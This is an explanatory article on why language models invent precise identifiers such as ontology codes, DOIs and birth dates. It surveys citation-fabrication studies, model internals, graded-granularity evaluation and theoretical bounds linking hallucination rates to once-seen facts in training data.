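# Why Language Models Invent Precise Identifiers Such as Numbers and Codes

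## What precise identifiers are and how a language model produces one

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They often describe a scientific paper, a symptom or a court case correctly but give it a false reference number. The number usually has the right format and the surrounding text expresses no doubt, so a reader has to look it up to notice the error.

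The codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a catalogue of about 19,000 signs and symptoms of human disease, are precise identifiers. Each consists of the letters HP, a colon and seven digits. The code for ataxia, the loss of coordination in voluntary movement, is HP:0001251. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) uses ataxia to show how software turns a doctor's note into data. The software matches "The patient was ataxic" to the entry "Ataxia", then matches the entry to its code. A model might identify the right entry, accurately describe ataxia and its frequent origin in the cerebellum, and then write HP:0001250, which is the code for seizure.

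That particular slip is hypothetical, but the pattern is common. In *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*, Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) had GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models match 1,820 neurological findings to the HPO. In most of the errors, the model named the right entry, or nearly the right one, but gave it a code that belonged to something else. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a stranger error. When asked for the code of "Vascular dilatation", ChatGPT-3.5 gave an entry that does not exist, "Arterial dilation", with the code HP:0012824, which belongs to "Severity".

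A *precise identifier* is a string or number that is right only if every character is right. A *gist-level fact* can be expressed in several acceptable ways. For example, "poor coordination", "clumsy, unsteady movement" and "a cerebellar sign" all describe ataxia well enough, and any year in the 1950s is close enough if the question is which decade someone was born in. Models get exact details wrong more often than general ones, and one wrong character can change the meaning of an identifier. In ICD-O, the international coding system for tumours, the digit after the slash gives the tumour's behaviour, with 0 for benign and 1 for uncertain. *MedProbeBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing medical guidelines, records GPT-4.1 giving a benign tumour the code 8854/1. The code looks plausible because its first four digits belong to a related family of fatty tumours, but the last digit wrongly labels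 the tumour as possibly malignant.

A *confabulation* is a fluent, specific and false answer that shows no sign of doubt. Many papers call it a hallucination. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) prefers "confabulation" because "hallucination" implies a false perception, whereas the model reconstructs an answer from patterns without detecting that the answer is wrong.

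What researchers count as an error matters more than the word they use for it. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNOMED CT, a much larger clinical vocabulary, and counted a code as a hallucination only if it was missing from the current US edition. When the researchers marked the phrases to be coded, 14% to 19% of the models' codes were missing from that edition. Another 41% to 56% existed but did not match the reference answer, and only 30% to 45% were correct. The company behind the study sells a rival coding system that also supplied many of the reference answers, so some of that mismatch may be disagreement about how specific a code should be. Confabulation covers both kinds of error, since a real code assigned to the wrong symptom is at least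 as misleading as a nonexistent one.

### Four kinds of identifier

HP:0001251 is an *arbitrary code*. Nothing about ataxia determines its digits, so the only way to get them is to have seen them or to look them up. DOIs, the permanent codes for scholarly publications, are also arbitrary codes, although many are only partly arbitrary. The DOI of the retriever paper by Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi is 10.3389/fdgth.2025.1495040. Here 10.3389 stands for the publisher, "fdgth" for the journal *Frontiers in Digital Health*, and 2025 for the year. Someone who remembers the citation and knows the publisher's format can work out those parts, but not 1495040.

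*Lexicalized codes* resemble the name of the thing they identify. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, contrast the gene symbol TP53, for tumor protein p53, with the opaque codes of the HPO. Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, argue that such symbols have become almost like words, because biologists write GFAP in running text to mean glial fibrillary acidic protein. Names of software packages work similarly. PyYAML, for instance, is a Python package that reads YAML files. A model can often build a lexicalized code from the name, which helps if the registered code follows the usual pattern but otherwise produces a believable fake.

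An episode number or a journal's volume number is a position in a sequence, so anyone who knows the order can find it by counting, which is not possible with an arbitrary code. A guess at an episode number that is off by one identifies the neighbouring episode.

Doses and populations are *measured quantities*, so a wrong value can still be close to the right one. A population figure that is 1% off may be good enough for many purposes, whereas HP:0001250, the code just before the one for ataxia, is no closer to ataxia in meaning than a code thousands of places away. A quantity is a precise identifier only when the task calls for the exact figure. A country's population rounded to the nearest million is a gist-level fact.

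### How the model writes a code

Before the network does anything, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*: words, parts of words or groups of digits. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left turns 0001251 into 000, 125 and 1. The network takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 152,000 entries in Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model at the centre of Kazei's study. A standard function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of the whole code is therefore a product:

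P(HP:0001251 | prompt) = P(HP: | prompt) × P(000 | prompt, HP:) × P(125 | prompt, HP:000) × P(1 | prompt, HP:000125)

The software can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*). With sampling, the same question may yield different codes on different days. After HP:000125, any of the ten digits makes a well-formed code. If the weights hold nothing about ataxia's code, the probabilities may spread over several digits, but the software still picks one with either method. GPT-4 has no built-in lookup mechanism, as Do and colleagues point out, so no step compares the finished string with the catalogue.

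A language model can also assign a high probability to text it has made up. The most confident confabulations that Kazei collected from Qwen3-1.7B had an average probability of about 0.95 per token.

The network itself is almost always a *transformer*, a stack of layers that all have the same structure. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which starts as a representation of the token alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as a sum, which in slightly simplified notation is:

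h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + FeedForward(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream after the attention part adds its output. *Attention layers* move information between positions, so a word's representation can depend on earlier words. *Feed-forward layers* (also called MLPs) work on each position separately and seem to retrieve many of the stored facts. Because every layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, researchers can examine what each one contributed.

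*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes an idealized case, the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". Attention first carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward layers there combine the two into a representation of the person, which triggers associations in the weights, including "plays basketball". A later attention layer moves the result to the last position, where the network predicts the next token. The network presumably processes a question about ataxia's code in a similar way, but the answer is several tokens long and the network has to get each of them right.

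In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's weights so that it assigns a high probability to each next token in a huge body of text. Formally, they maximize the sum of log P(token | all tokens before it). Every token counts equally in that sum, so a wrong last digit in HP:0001251 matters no more than a poor guess at a preposition. *Post-training* then uses example answers and human ratings to turn the text predictor into an assistant. It can also teach the model to decline to answer. Kazei notes, for instance, that the makers of Llama 3 generated refusals for questions the model had been answering confidently but wrongly.

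A model's *parametric memory* is what it can produce from its weights alone. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) describes it as knowledge that pretraining encodes in the weights and that a user can query without external retrieval. Text in the prompt is a different source. If the prompt contains the line "Ataxia, HP:0001251", the model only has to find and copy it.

### Tools for looking inside

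Researchers can learn little from a wrong code about why the model produced it, so much of the evidence comes from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it generates text.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property off those activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but Barez and colleagues stress that the model may not use it, and that a probe's failure does not show that the information is absent. Kazei adds that the probe should beat a classifier given only the text of the question. Otherwise, the probe may have learned only which questions are hard.

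A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret each entry, called a feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, which lets them find features nobody had thought to look for. But some features are artefacts of the method or have no effect on the language model's output.

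A *causal intervention* changes a model's activations while it runs to see how the output changes. One could run a model on "ataxia", copy the activations of one layer into a run on "seizure", and see whether the last digit of the code changes from 0 to 1. If it does, the output depends on something in those activations. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because another part of the network may carry the same information. Even a successful intervention rarely gives a full explanation. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit (a set of connected components) explains 60% to 80% of a behaviour's variation.

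### Where an identifier can go wrong

It is hard to infer the cause of an error from a wrong HPO code, because a bad guess at the digits can look like a mix-up between two symptoms. Hier and colleagues count 18,988 HPO terms, and 34% of the codes start with 000. That makes roughly 6,500 codes for the 10,000 numbers from 0000000 to 0009999, so if a model produced the last four digits of ataxia's code at random, the result would belong to a real finding about two times in three.

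An identifier can fail at any of five stages.

1. The model never learned it. Training showed the term and its code together too rarely, or not at all. Wang and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 2 could not link HPO terms to their codes; for "Vascular dilatation" it wrote an arbitrary string of digits.

2. The model learned it but does not retrieve it. After Wang and colleagues had trained Llama 2 on sentences that pair each HPO term with its code, it was over 99% accurate when they used the wording of those sentences. It struggled when they rephrased the question, even though the terms were the same and the codes were evidently in the weights. Pericharla and colleagues cite an estimate that even the best models retrieve only about 65% of the facts they know.

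3. The model retrieves a value that belongs to something else. Asked for the SNOMED CT code of MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave 787-2, as Born and colleagues report. That is a correct code for MCV in LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. At other times it gave 33728-7, the LOINC code for the size of a tumour.

4. The model miswrites it. The right code may be available in part and still come out with a wrong digit. SNOMED CT codes end in a check digit, which anyone can compute from the digits before it. In the tests by Born and colleagues, between 19% and 54% of the distinct codes that the models wrote without a search step broke the vocabulary's formatting rules, nearly always at the check digit. This proves that the codes are malformed, but a single slip and a wholly invented number would both fail the check (an invented one would pass about one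 time in ten).

5. The model guesses when it should have abstained, that is, said "I don't know" or declined to give a value. Sometimes there is no right answer to retrieve. Angelman's syndrome is a disease with no entry in the HPO, yet *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 gave it the code for "Decreased body weight" and GPT-4 the code for "Poor wound healing". Abstention would also have kept a failure at any of the other stages from turning into a false code.

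## How much more often exact details are wrong than general ones

A citation contains both general and exact details. Its title and author names describe the paper in words, and a reader can usually still find the paper if one of them is slightly wrong. Its DOI is a precise identifier. Researchers can check each part separately to compare how often general and exact details are wrong for the same paper.

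### Inside a citation

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o in June 2025 to write six short literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 citations. Two reviews covered major depression, which has an enormous literature, two covered binge eating disorder, and two covered body dysmorphic disorder, a less studied condition in which people are preoccupied with supposed flaws in their appearance. The researchers then searched for every cited work in Google Scholar, PubMed and other databases.

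Of GPT-4o's 176 citations, 35 matched no existing work, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained at least one mistake. The DOI was wrong in 51 of the 135 real citations that had a DOI to check (37.8%), while the author list was wrong in 21 of the 141 (14.9%). GPT-4o got DOIs wrong about two and a half times as often as author lists, but it got the other 84 DOIs exactly right.

An older experiment shows a similar pattern. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 student-style papers on 42 topics for *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). The papers cited 636 works. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the works it cited, and GPT-4 invented 18%. The table gives the percentage of citations to real works with a mistake in each part, for both experiments.

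| Part of the citation | GPT-3.5 (Walters and Wilder) | GPT-4 (Walters and Wilder) | GPT-4o (Linardon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 6% | 3% | 16% |
| Authors | 14% | 6% | 15% |
| Journal | 14% | 4% | 15% |
| Year | 22% | 16% | 23% |
| Volume, issue, pages | 34% (any of the three) | 13% (any of the three) | 28% to 30% (each) |
| DOI | not measured | not measured | 38% |

In every column of the table, the numbers are wrong more often than the words. Some of the years are wrong because, for older works, the models often gave the date when someone posted the text online. The topics differ, so the table does not show that GPT-4o is worse than GPT-4.

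Linardon and colleagues also cite a test of GPT-3.5 by Mugaanyi and colleagues in which the gap was much wider. The model made up about a quarter of its citations in both the natural sciences and the humanities, but 62% of the DOIs in the natural sciences and 89% in the humanities were false.

GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 of the 35 papers it had invented. Twelve of those DOIs led nowhere, and 21 led to real but unrelated articles, a mistake similar to giving ataxia the code for seizure. A reader who only checks whether the link opens would accept most of these references.

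In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) set an easier task, in which the model did not have to come up with a paper itself. He gave gpt-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, the title, authors and year of 50 publications about COVID-19 and asked it to fill in the rest of each record. The model left the DOI blank for 38 of them, which is much better than inventing them all. But the 12 DOIs it supplied were all wrong (eight did not resolve and four led to other records), so the fact that it gave a DOI was no evidence that the DOI was correct.

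Boudourides also asked the model which later papers had cited each publication. For an article on nerve damage in long COVID, it listed five. Their titles were on the right subject and their years fitted the database's records, but none of the five DOIs was valid.

### Invented references in published papers

People check at least some of what a chatbot writes before they publish it, so error rates in published papers are far lower. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University audited biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and reported the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they verified 97.1 million references and found that 4,046 of them were to works that do not exist. About one paper in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023, compared with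 one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

These figures give a sense of scale, but they do not measure how often identifiers are wrong. When the auditors found the cited work under a different identifier, they classed it as a "reference error" and left it out of the 4,046. The audit also cannot establish who or what invented a reference. Practical Neurology reports that possible causes include careless use of AI, paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct.

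A second audit, by Zhao and colleagues, produced a much larger number. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits and gives Zhao's estimate as 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, across PubMed Central and three preprint collections. The estimated rate that year ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which is best known for social science. The two audits covered different collections and used different methods. Topaz and colleagues checked only references that came with an identifier, so their count excludes invented references without one.

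Other audits start from the title. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found hallucinated references in about 300 of them, or 1.7%. Software first searched a database for each cited title, and people then checked the titles it could not find. A reference with a correct title but a false DOI would pass that search.

Direct counts of false identifiers can also be wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations it examined in AI survey papers could not be resolved. The revised version withdraws that figure because the software had misread the text of PDF files, and a misread DOI looks just like an invented one.

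### Coarse and fine answers to the same question

Models get some citation fields wrong more often than others, but a DOI and an author list are different facts. Asking a model for the same fact at two levels of detail gives a cleaner comparison.

In the COVID-19 test by Boudourides, gpt-4.1-mini gave the right year for 48 of the 50 publications but the right full date for only five. The year was in the prompt, so the model only had to copy it, and its accuracy on years doesn't show that it knew them. For the month and day, it usually wrote 1 January, which gave a well-formed date that was wrong for most papers.

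His test on 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850 is more informative, since the prompt contained only their names. For Kuno Fischer, a German historian of philosophy, the model gave a birth date of 22 April 1824, but Wikidata, a public database, lists 23 July 1824. Across the group, 73% of the model's birth dates matched neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, a similar database, even though the scoring accepted some dates that were only partly right.

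Accuracy drops comparably for places. Of the countries of citizenship that the model named, 59% matched Wikidata, but only 14% of the birthplaces did. The comparison is imperfect because citizenship and birthplace are different facts, and a German-sounding name is a good clue to a country but a poor one to a town. Still, the model does worse on exact answers even when they are town names rather than numbers.

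Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built a test around such differences called GRANOLA QA, short for "granularity of labels". Their opening example is the birthday of Mark Bils, an American economist. In December 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the date several times, and its answers included March 22, 1958, May 19, 1958 and August 15, 1958. The correct date is December 1, 1958. An ordinary test would mark all of these answers wrong, as if the model knew nothing about Bils's birth, even though they all give the correct year.

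To measure this, the researchers took 12,452 questions from an existing set and gave each a list of correct answers, ranked from most specific to most general. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England. A language model, PaLM 2-L, wrote the more general answers from short Wikidata descriptions. The researchers checked a sample of 124 questions by hand and found no false answers. In that sample, 6% of the questions had an answer that was too trivial (such as "a music label" when the question asks which label), and 9% had an answer that was out of order.

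They score each response in two ways. Let i* be the position of the finest answer on the list that the response matches. Then:

accuracy = 1 if the response matches any answer on the list, and 0 otherwise

informativeness = exp(−λ(i* − 1)), or 0 if it matches none

The constant λ sets how quickly credit falls as answers get coarser. Suppose the list for Bils is the full date, then "December 1958", then "1958", and λ is 0.5. All three count as accurate, but the full date scores 1 for informativeness, the month and year 0.61, and the year alone 0.37.

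Ordinary decoding seldom produces the coarse answers that this scoring rewards. When PaLM 2-L always chose the most probable next token, 49.5% of its responses matched the finest answer, 5.6% matched only a coarser one, and 44.9% were wrong at every level. Accepting coarser answers added so little because the model tended to give specific wrong answers instead of vaguer correct ones.

The researchers then changed how the model answers. Their method, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), has two steps:

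1. Sample several responses to the same question.
2. Ask a language model to state what the responses have in common, or to reply "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

For the three Bils dates, the result should be "1958". If all the samples agree on the full date, DRAG keeps it. The method thus uses disagreement between samples to estimate how much detail the model can support.

With DRAG, the difference between lenient and strict scoring grew from about five points to nearly 20. Both scores are for the same responses, so this is not a 20-point improvement over ordinary decoding. For the smaller PaLM 2-M, the share of wrong answers fell from 50% to between 35% and 37%, and the share of coarse but correct answers rose from 5% to 20%. By subtraction, the share of exact correct answers fell from about 45% to about 37%, so the aggregation step must have made some correct answers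 less specific. Allowing the model to say "I don't know" reduced errors by a similar amount, but left about 20% of the questions unanswered, compared with 7% for DRAG.

The difference was largest for obscure subjects. As the number of Wikipedia page views for a subject fell, strict accuracy dropped steeply, while the lenient accuracy of DRAG's answers levelled off. Yona and colleagues take this to mean that the models contain less detailed knowledge of rare entities, which strict tests make look like total ignorance. They say the main weakness of this interpretation is that coarse answers are easier to guess. If a person with a Russian-sounding name never appeared in a model's training data, the model can still answer "Russia" and will often be right. The experiments do not separate such guesses from knowledge, and they cover only the PaLM 2 family, which Google released in 2023.

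DRAG would help little with the code for ataxia. If three samples gave HP:0001250, HP:0001251 and HP:0001257, their common part would be HP:000125, which doesn't identify a symptom or even narrow down the kind. An arbitrary code, unlike a birthday, has no coarser version that is still true, so the only useful coarse answer is to describe ataxia and leave out the code.

### Types of fact and topics of conversation

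If numbers as such were the problem, models should do worst on measured quantities. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, tested this with 2,000 facts from a database that links Wikidata to Wikipedia articles. They divided the facts equally among four types, turned each into a simple question and gave the model no documents to consult. On English facts, GPT-4o was wrong in these proportions:

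| Type of fact | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% |
| Relations between people or organizations | 31.7% |
| Quantities | 16.5% |
| Places | 12.8% |

Accuracy is lowest for dates, as one would expect if exactness is hard. But GPT-4o was wrong about relations, such as who someone's spouse was, nearly twice as often as about quantities, even though the answer to a question about a spouse is a name, not a number. The low error rate for places also contrasts with Boudourides's results, in which gpt-4.1-mini got most of the philosophers' birthplaces wrong. However, the models differ, and minor nineteenth-century philosophers are a much harder sample.

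Many of the errors seem to be mix-ups. In 34% of the wrong answers the model confused related entities, and in 28% it substituted one date for another, such as a death date for a birth date. Another 24% were distorted values with the correct unit. The researchers did not ask about identifiers, although their database contains them.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) labelled two exchanges from each of 400 conversations that ordinary users had with chatbots between April and August 2023. Of the 800 responses, 31.4% contained a hallucination, which in this study includes ignoring the question or contradicting an earlier statement. The rate was 60% for mathematics and number problems, 60% for dates and calendars, 36% for medicine and 32% for geography.

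This is weak evidence about precise identifiers. The 400 conversations fall into 24 topics, an average of about 17 each, so a few conversations more or less would noticeably change a topic's rate. Nearly half of the conversations come from Vicuna-13B, a small open model of that year. Many of the number errors are calculation errors. For instance, one model got a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball wrong, although the question included all the numbers it needed.

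None of these studies reports separate error rates for drug doses, court docket numbers or episode numbers, and the 38% error rate for DOIs may not apply to them. The quantities in *FactNet* are the closest to doses, but mountain heights and drug doses differ in how often people write them down and how much rounding is harmless.

### How much of the gap comes from scoring

Exact details may appear to be wrong more often than general ones partly because researchers grade them more strictly. A grader can accept an author's name with a missing initial but not a DOI with a wrong digit.

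The COVID-19 dates show how much the grading rule can matter. When Boudourides scored the same 50 answers under several rules, 48 were correct under the loosest, 15 under his standard rule and five under exact matching. His DOIs scored zero under every rule he tried, but that doesn't show they would also fail a rule better suited to DOIs. His software compares text in blocks separated by spaces, hyphens or commas, and many DOIs form a single block, so even the loosest rule gave them little chance of partial credit.

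Stricter grading also raises the error rate for names. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) evaluates 2,793 references that newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, produced in a standard format. The share of author fields marked wrong was 9.3% when only the first author's surname had to match, and 20.4% when the same fields were graded on every author's surname. DOIs and issue numbers were still the least accurate fields, partly because the models often left them out.

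An author list graded this way is close to being a precise identifier, since one missing name makes it wrong. This helps explain results that seem to contradict the general pattern. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), for instance, author lists fail more often than any other field, including DOIs. The useful distinction is between answers that have to match completely and answers that can vary, and either kind can consist of words.

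The comparison by Linardon and colleagues has a different problem, which is how they selected the citations. They counted a citation as real only if they could find a work that closely matched its title and authors. If GPT-4o garbled both for a real paper, they counted the citation as fabricated and never counted its author list as an error. A wrong DOI did not exclude a citation, so the author lists of the 141 real citations had already passed a test that the DOIs had not. Walters and Wilder used nearly the same rule, so their low error rates for titles and authors have the same flaw.

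Counting every fabricated citation as an error in both fields puts a rough limit on the effect. Author lists are then wrong in 56 of 176 citations (32%) and DOIs in 84 of 168 (50%), so the ratio falls from about 2.5 to 1.6. This overcorrects if GPT-4o invented most of the 35 papers outright, because an invented paper has no correct authors or DOI to get wrong. The true ratio is probably between 1.6 and 2.5.

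Some of the gap comes from strict grading, but the grading reflects what people use identifiers for. A reader can find a paper even if an author's name is misspelt, whereas a DOI that is nearly right leads to a different paper or an error page.

Familiarity is harder to control for. Comparing error rates for a famous person's birth decade and an obscure paper's DOI would mostly measure the effect of fame. In the general reviews by GPT-4o, 18% of the DOIs were wrong for major depression and 74% for body dysmorphic disorder. This gap is larger than the one between DOIs and authors, though it rests on only 33 and 19 citations. In *FactNet*, GPT-4o's error rate similarly rose from 22% for English facts to 44% for facts from the languages with the least coverage.

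Comparing fields within one citation removes only part of that difference. Many reference lists print a paper's authors and title without its DOI, so a model has probably seen the DOI less often. None of these studies counted how often each field appeared in the training data, and for GPT-4o only OpenAI could. Still, DOIs were wrong more often than author lists in all six reviews by Linardon and colleagues, from the most familiar topic to the least.

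## How much information an identifier carries, and why guessing it fails

An exact detail is harder to guess than a general one because there are more ways to get it wrong. Information theory measures the difficulty in *bits*. One bit is the information it takes to choose between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. For M equally likely options:

information = log₂(M) bits

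A blind guess is then right one time in M.

| What the model has to supply | Possible values | Bits | Chance that a blind guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two options | 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Decade of birth, if the century is known | 10 | 3.3 | 1 in 10 |
| Birth date without the year | 365 | 8.5 | 1 in 365 |
| An existing HPO code | 18,988 | 14.2 | 1 in 18,988 |
| Full birth date, if the century is known | 36,525 | 15.2 | 1 in 36,525 |
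| Any seven-digit code | 10,000,000 | 23.3 | 1 in 10 million |

The two rows for codes differ in how many numbers the model has to choose from. The format of an HPO code allows ten million numbers, so picking the right one for ataxia takes 23.3 bits of information. If the model has also learned which 18,988 codes exist, the number drops to 14.2 bits, but this makes almost no practical difference. On the 1,820 findings in the test by Hier and colleagues, picking existing codes at random would give about 0.1 correct answers in total on average, compared with 910 for guessing between two options each time.

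Partial knowledge of a code doesn't help much either. Suppose a model's weights narrow the ten million numbers to 100 equally likely ones. The model then has 16.6 of the 23.3 bits, or 71% of the information, but its guess is right only one time in 100. By contrast, a birth date narrowed to 100 consecutive days would usually still give the right year.

An answer is hard to guess when it has many possible values of similar likelihood, whether or not it contains digits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, contrast a passport number, which has very many possible values, with a person's gender, which has few. They also name the invented people in their experiments from a pool of 160 million combinations, so each name carries 27.3 bits, more than a seven-digit code. Real names are easier to guess because some are far more common than others and the context often gives clues.

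When the options are not equally likely, a model still lacks −log₂ P bits of information, where P is the probability it assigns to the right answer. This is zero bits if P is 1 and one bit if P is 1/2.

### Why pretraining leads to guesses

These odds do harm because models can guess when they don't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

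Two years earlier, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that pretraining pushes a model towards such guesses at a rate one can estimate from the training text. Their theorem concerns *arbitrary* facts. As *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarizes the distinction, a model has to learn arbitrary facts from observations, while the truth of *systematic* facts follows from rules. The check digit of a SNOMED CT code is systematic, so the theorem does not explain why models get it wrong.

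The proof starts from the Good–Turing estimate of how much a sample has missed. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The estimated chance that the next statement will give a person's birthday for the first time is then 200/1,000, or 20%. This is because any of the 1,000 statements could have come last, and it would have been new only if no other statement repeated it, which is true of 200 of them. With a million statements, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the true probability at least 99% of the time.

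The argument then takes three more steps:

1. A *calibrated* model's probabilities match real frequencies. Among the facts it produces with probability z, the average frequency in real text is also z. If 20% of future statements will give facts missing from the training text, a calibrated model has to give at least about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen.
2. The model cannot tell which of the unseen statements are true, because the facts are arbitrary.
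3. False statements far outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

The exact result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis_b(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

- g(H) is the hallucination rate, the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n, the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala call these facts monofacts.
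- Mis_b(g, p) is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1. It measures how far the model's probabilities g are from the true frequencies p when one sorts statements into b groups by the probability the model gives them.
- s describes how rare the truth is. The number of facts is at most e^(−s) times the number of possible falsehoods.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails because of an unlucky draw of facts and training text.

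For 99% certainty, Kalai and Vempala simplify this to:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The 2023 bound depends on the number of wrong alternatives because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods. A seven-digit code has 9,999,999 wrong values for each right one, so this lowers the bound by only 0.003 percentage points. A birthday has 364 wrong values, so the amount subtracted is 300/364, or 0.82. The bound therefore gives no information about birthdays unless more than 82% of the training statements are monofacts.

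It also assumes *regularity*, meaning that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Birthdays violate this, because once the training text gives a person's birthday, the other 364 dates are certainly wrong. Kalai and Vempala allow for some irregularity by multiplying the ratio by a constant r of at least 1, which weakens the bound further. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without the assumption about frequencies, the error term also grows with the size of the training set, until the bound becomes vacuous.

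However, no general bound could be much higher than MF. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple algorithm that memorizes every fact in the training data and otherwise produces random unseen statements. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most MF.

### From writing answers to judging them

Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not cover prompts or models that can say "I don't know", but the 2025 paper covers both. Kalai and his co-authors published a revised version of that paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

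They compare writing a correct answer with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid: given a text, decide whether it is valid or an error. Half of the test texts are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. Let E be the set of plausible errors and |E| their number. The model's verdict on a text is "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Then:

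err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test texts that it misjudges.
- |V| is the number of valid texts.
- δ is now a measure of miscalibration and no longer a chance of failure. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the probability that they have in the training distribution.

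The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. Below the threshold, the misjudged texts are the valid ones. If the model is calibrated, it gives all the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. Each valid text there gets at most 1/|E|, so together the valid texts get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

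With prompts, the sets of valid and wrong answers depend on the question c, and the ratio becomes the largest |V_c| divided by the smallest |E_c|. For arbitrary facts, there are two valid answers to each question, the right one and "I don't know". If the training data never answer a question, a model can do no better than a coin toss at judging answers to it. It misjudges half of these cases on average, and the factor of 2 turns that half back into the full probability of meeting an unanswered question. The Good–Turing method estimates this probability by the *singleton rate*, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. With probability of at least 99%, any learning algorithm satisfies:

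err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Some calibrated algorithm also achieves, with the same probability:

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

Here min|E_c| and max|E_c| are the smallest and largest numbers of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 million examples, each giving someone's birthday, and 20 million of them are the only example for that person. The singleton rate is then 0.2, and every question has 364 wrong answers. The lower bound on the error rate is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ. Since δ is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, such a model gives a false birthday at least 18.0% of the time. The upper bound is 20.1%. With only one million examples and the same singleton rate, the lower bound drops to 7.7% because the estimate is less certain.

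The algorithm behind the upper bound memorizes every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once, so this result does not mean that models get once-mentioned birthdays wrong. The algorithm's errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data, and the singletons are used only to estimate how often such people come up.

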